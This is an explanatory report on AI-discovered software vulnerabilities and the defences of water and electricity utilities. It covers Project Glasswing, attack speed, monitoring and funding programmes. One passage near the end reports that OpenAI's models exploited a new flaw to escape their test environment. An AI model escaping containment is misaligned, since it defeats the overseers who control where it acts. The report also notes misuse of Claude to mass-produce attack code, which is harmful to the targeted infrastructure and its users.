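AI models can now find large numbers of previously unknown vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In a separate search of free software, reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

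Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Ivezic infers that industrial equipment must be in a worse state. Far fewer people have examined the software inside most industrial controllers, and much of it is old. Its obscurity has given it some protection, because few researchers had the time or equipment to study it. A model that can study thousands of programs might remove that protection for everyone at once.

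There is little public evidence to test this inference. Anthropic's published totals don't separate industrial products from the rest. Dragos joined Project Glasswing to examine its own software and promised to share what it learned, but its announcement contains no findings. Dragos says most AI tools for finding flaws were built and tested on ordinary IT systems. Its products monitor control networks, so flaws in them would matter, but the number of those flaws wouldn't show how many exist in the controllers that run pumps. Nozomi Networks, which sells similar products, has also joined and has announced no results.

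In May, Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported complaints from industrial technology firms that Anthropic had left out of the first group given access to Mythos. HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* objected that the programme also omitted small water utilities and rural electric cooperatives. Leaving out suppliers was probably the bigger problem, since a small utility doesn't write its controllers' software and can't fix it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join, including some from the power and water industries.

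For now, newly discovered flaws add little to the risk utilities face, because attackers seldom need them to get in. Hackers in the spring campaign against American controllers used the manufacturers' own software, and the attacker at Monterrey relied on flaws that were already public. Ivezic concedes that some widely used industrial protocols don't check who is sending a command, so an intruder who has reached the control network may not need a flaw at all.

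Flaws discovered by AI could increase the danger most for the best-defended utilities, which until now have mainly had to worry about states. A large electricity company with strong passwords and no devices exposed to the internet may be safe from hacktivists, yet still depend on a firewall or remote-access product with a flaw nobody has found. Such a company is also a more valuable target than a village water scheme.

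Slow repairs make this worse. According to Anthropic, developers take two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview has found. Ivezic says that in many industries the next chance to install an update is 12 to 18 months away, because staff first have to shut down the process. If both figures applied to one controller, writing the fix would take up less than 4% of the time that the plant stayed vulnerable, so faster programming would barely shorten that time. Once the maker had published the fix, attackers could also compare the old and new software to work out what the flaw was, and AI may make that easier.

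Early access to Mythos Preview gave defenders a temporary advantage. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's September review of misuse included an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates, so at least some people outside governments and established security firms were already using Claude to produce attack code in quantity. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

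Investigators have already seen OpenAI's models use a new flaw against real systems to escape their test environment. For utilities, the equivalent evidence would be an intrusion at a well-protected company through a flaw that a model had discovered. One such intrusion would show that this can happen, but they would have to become common among companies that had already fixed their known weaknesses to show that new flaws had changed the threat to utilities. If Dragos or another Glasswing partner publishes results for industrial software, those could indicate sooner how likely that is.

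## Do utilities need different defences against AI-assisted attacks?

Most of the measures that US agencies recommended to utilities in 2026 are ones they had recommended for years. There is no public case of an AI-assisted attacker getting past these measures at a utility that had adopted them, which counts against this being a new kind of attack. But the known attackers mostly targeted utilities that had not adopted the measures, so the measures have had little testing. AI also gives defenders less time to notice an intruder, which weakens some measures more than others.

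### How much of the advice is new?

In August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA told owners of Siemens controllers to list every controller, install security updates, take controllers off the internet, tighten access and watch for unauthorised activity. The advice after the July attacks on water systems was similar. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky summarise it as disconnecting equipment from the internet where feasible and using robust passwords.

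CISA recommended much the same in its February 2016 alert on the Ukrainian blackout. In May 2025, four US agencies reduced the advice to five steps in a fact sheet, *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*. The August advisory tells all owners of controllers to follow those steps.

| Measure | Guidance before 2026 | August 2026 advisory | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
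| Take controllers off the internet | 2016 and 2025 | Yes | Attackers used the internet to lock utilities out in July 2026 |
| Replace default and weak passwords | 2025 | Yes | Every login attempt on Monterrey's gateway failed |
| Separate office and control networks | 2016 and 2025 | Yes | Monterrey's intruder could try the gateway from the office network |
| Install security updates | 2016 | Yes | The attacker in Mexico had exploits for 20 known flaws |
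| Be ready to run the plant by hand | 2016 and 2025 | Only by reference to the 2025 fact sheet | Braham's water was running again in a couple of hours |

The August advisory adds some signs of attack to look for. The attackers disguised AI-generated scripts as monitoring tools, so the agencies suggest checking for unauthorised monitoring software and for connections whose timing suggests a script rather than a person. A script written by a person would leave the same traces. The agencies also warn that AI lets attackers adapt quickly to defences. If so, a rule that detects a particular script will go out of date sooner, but a rewritten script still can't reach a controller that has no connection to the internet.

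In each of two recent cases, one standard defence would not have been enough. A stronger password would not have stopped TURNTAG, though disconnecting the controllers would have. At the second Polish heat-and-power plant, the attackers entered through a grid company's private mobile network, so a search for devices on the public internet would not have found that route. The evidence that AI helped write TURNTAG is second-hand, and CERT Polska reports no use of AI in the attack on the plant.

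### What speed changes

Dragos concludes from the Monterrey case that defenders now have less time between a breach of the office network and an attempt on the control system. That is probably right, but in earlier cases even slow intruders had more than enough time. Sandworm was in the Ukrainian power companies' networks for months before the 2015 blackout, and Volt Typhoon spent more than 300 days in the network at Littleton. An intruder's speed makes little difference if nobody is monitoring the network.

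The speed of an attack matters a good deal to a utility that monitors its systems. If someone checks for security alerts once every working day, an intruder who needs a month to find the control system will be there for about twenty checks, while one who needs six hours on a Friday night will be there for none. To catch the second intruder, the utility would need monitoring at all hours and someone with the authority to disconnect things at night. Neither measure is new, but both are expensive for a small town.

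AI may also shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack. Here the effect is larger for office computers than for controllers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fix comes out on the day of disclosure and that AI cuts the time attackers need to exploit the flaw from 30 days to one:

| Equipment | Days until the owner installs the fix | Days at risk before | Days at risk with AI |
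|---|---|---|---|
| Office computer | 14 | 0 | 13 |
| Controller | 365 | 335 | 364 |

The controller's time at risk grows by only about 9%, because it was already at risk for most of the year. Known flaws in industrial systems can go unfixed for years (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*). Utilities that can't update a controller quickly have always had to protect it in other ways. Their office networks may now need faster updates, because an intruder like the one in Monterrey starts there.

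Nick Andersen of CISA says the basics of defence still apply, according to Kauffman. But more attacks weaken some measures more than others. A controller disconnected from the internet is as safe from a thousand internet attackers as from one, while engineers who travel between damaged plants can run out of time as more plants are attacked.

### Prevention or detection?

Dragos argues that strategies based only on prevention will become less effective as AI models improve. It still considers firewalls, separated networks, password changes and updates necessary, but it also wants utilities to monitor their control networks and be ready to respond when an attacker gets through.

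Dragos sells this kind of monitoring. The August advisory names its product and two competitors' as examples of what utilities could install, though the agencies disclaim any endorsement. CyberScoop reports that Accenture, a consulting company, has announced it will buy a majority stake in Dragos for $3.25 billion. The argument about shrinking time also appears in coverage of the deal, such as Help Net Security's *Accenture to buy Dragos, runZero, and NetRise in $4.2 billion cybersecurity deal*. Because Dragos and its investors have a large financial interest in this argument, it needs support from cases in which neither they nor Dragos' customers have a stake.

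At the second Polish plant, staff blamed a contractor for what turned out to be an attack, and the investigation took months, which better monitoring might have shortened. The TURNTAG attacks also went largely unnoticed for months, though most of what outsiders know about them comes from Dragos itself. An operator could have spotted the changed settings by comparing them with a saved copy.

These cases suggest that detection is useful whether or not attackers use AI, but they don't show AI making prevention fail. At Monterrey the attacker got into the office network, but a password stopped them at the gateway. Dragos' recommended defence against AI-assisted attacks is also older than the attacks. It is a set of five controls from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The framework dates from 2022, and Robert M. Lee, Dragos' chief executive, co-wrote it.

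Faster attacks don't clearly strengthen the case for detection, either. An alarm helps only if somebody responds before the attacker acts, so faster attackers make alarms less useful to a utility with nobody on duty.

It makes sense for a small utility with an exposed controller to fix the exposure before buying monitoring. Most of the exposed water-system screens that Censys found in 2024 were closed to outsiders within seven months, after little more than a warning to the vendor and the EPA. Monitoring makes more sense for a large electricity company that has long since closed such gaps, because the attackers it still has to worry about can get past good prevention and it can afford staff to respond to alarms.

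### Why utilities haven't done it already

The thousands of devices affected in July 2026 give a rough idea of how many are still exposed worldwide. The true number is probably higher, since the attackers are unlikely to have found every exposed device. The Censys search counted devices directly, but it covered only one make of screen.

Rural water systems are short of money, have ageing equipment and usually employ no security experts (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky write that about 80% of American water systems lack even basic protection. They take this figure from a senator's press release, so it may be rough.

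The August advisory warns that outside contractors may have remote access to controllers whose owners don't realise the equipment is exposed. Other owners know about the exposure but hesitate to fix it because, as Sabin points out, testing and upgrading equipment can interrupt the service. If a utility disconnects a remote pump, someone has to drive out to it, or the utility has to pay for a safer way of reaching it.

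American water utilities are also under little legal pressure to improve their cybersecurity. In 2023 the EPA issued a memo interpreting its existing rules as covering cybersecurity, which would have made audits of water systems compulsory. The EPA withdrew the memo after several Republican-led states challenged it in court and much of the water industry opposed it. The agency can still require risk assessments and emergency plans, and it can act on critical flaws in an emergency, but many small systems fall outside its authority. Operators of the high-voltage grid have had to meet mandatory federal security standards for more than fifteen years.

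A bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff would set tiered standards for water systems and provide $600 million a year. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has slashed the funding and staff of CISA, the federal agency that utilities would turn to for advice, and proposed further cuts, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026).

### Help since August 2026

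Most of the new help is voluntary and free. The Water Watch Center, run by the National Rural Water Association and the hacker group DEF CON Franklin, pays security firms to advise rural utilities and monitor their networks. More than 100 water systems have contacted the center since August, according to *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026).

The White House chose Texas for a six-month pilot called Project Watershed 250. Starks (2026), in *'Watershed 250' test program in Texas looks to private sector*, contrasts its volunteer companies with the audits the EPA had tried to impose. In *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026), Texas Cyber Command promises assessments and hands-on repairs but does not say how many participants there will be, in a state with more than 7,400 public water systems. Sabin (2026), in *Trump administration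 tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*, reports that the White House had been preparing the pilot for months, so it was not simply a reaction to the July attacks.

OpenAI has made the largest pledge. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access to its security models, along with training and support. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* that water and electricity utilities will share this with banks, charities and local governments, first in the United States and then abroad. An early pilot will include some water-system defenders.

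Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute have set up a foundation that offers monitoring tools, help installing them, and training. It accepts water, electricity and gas utilities with less than $100 million in annual revenue, which its founders say is 97% of them (Greig, 2026, *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*). Dragos already had a programme with the same revenue limit in 2023.

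| Programme | Announced or launched in 2026 | Sum | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water Watch Center | August | Not stated | Utilities in 26 states |
| Project Watershed 250 | 31 August | Companies donate services | Texas; number of utilities not stated |
| EPA grants | 31 August | $11.75 million | Ten projects |
| OpenAI's Daybreak initiative | 3 September | $1 billion | Many sectors; number of utilities not stated |
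| Anthropic's infrastructure programme | 8 October | Not stated | Eleven partner companies |
| Accenture, Dragos and SANS foundation | 20 October | $10 million | Up to 500 utilities |

If the foundation fills all 500 places, its money comes to about $20,000 per utility. Even if all 500 were small water systems and the Water Watch Center helped another hundred, the two programmes would reach little more than 1% of the 45,000 small systems that Kramer and his co-authors count. The EPA grants, which also cover extreme weather, go to midsize and large water systems, so they don't help the smallest.

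In the electricity sector, S&P Global reports that an executive order of 2 June directed federal agencies to help local utilities and others get AI security tools. The association of publicly owned power utilities has started a programme to help its members assess their security.

The companies have an interest in donating their products, because a utility that comes to rely on one may later pay for it. Greig reports, however, that the foundation sets no time limit on free access. Much of what these programmes offer is ordinary security work that utilities needed before attackers had AI, such as finding and fixing weaknesses and watching for intruders.

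### Can AI help the defenders?

The best public evidence that AI helps defend industrial equipment is still the test at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which Anthropic presents as a proof of concept. Defenders who can rebuild an attack in hours could quickly test a fix against it, but the laboratory practised on a simulated water plant, which a small utility doesn't have.

Anthropic is offering models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that protect industrial systems. Its partners include Rockwell Automation, which makes the controllers that attackers locked in July. Working through suppliers is sensible, because a supplier can fix a flaw for thousands of utilities that couldn't fix it themselves. But according to Constantin, Anthropic hasn't said who will pay for the computing, and it is unclear how the partners will test fixes without disrupting utilities. Anthropic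 concedes that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". Dragos, another partner, says AI adds to its established research and is "not a substitute for it".

Small utilities might benefit more from a simpler use of AI, asking a model about their own equipment. If a model can explain an unfamiliar controller to an attacker, it can explain the same controller to a town's only water operator, who also knows how the tank, pump and mains fit together. The operator could ask how to turn off remote access or save a copy of the settings. But the model's answer might be wrong, and an operator who acts on it could accidentally cut off the town's water.

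Project Watershed 250 could provide better evidence when its six-month run finishes, around the end of February 2027. If Texas publishes how many weaknesses the participants found and fixed, how long each took, and which ones the AI tools helped with, other states could judge whether the tools are worth paying for.
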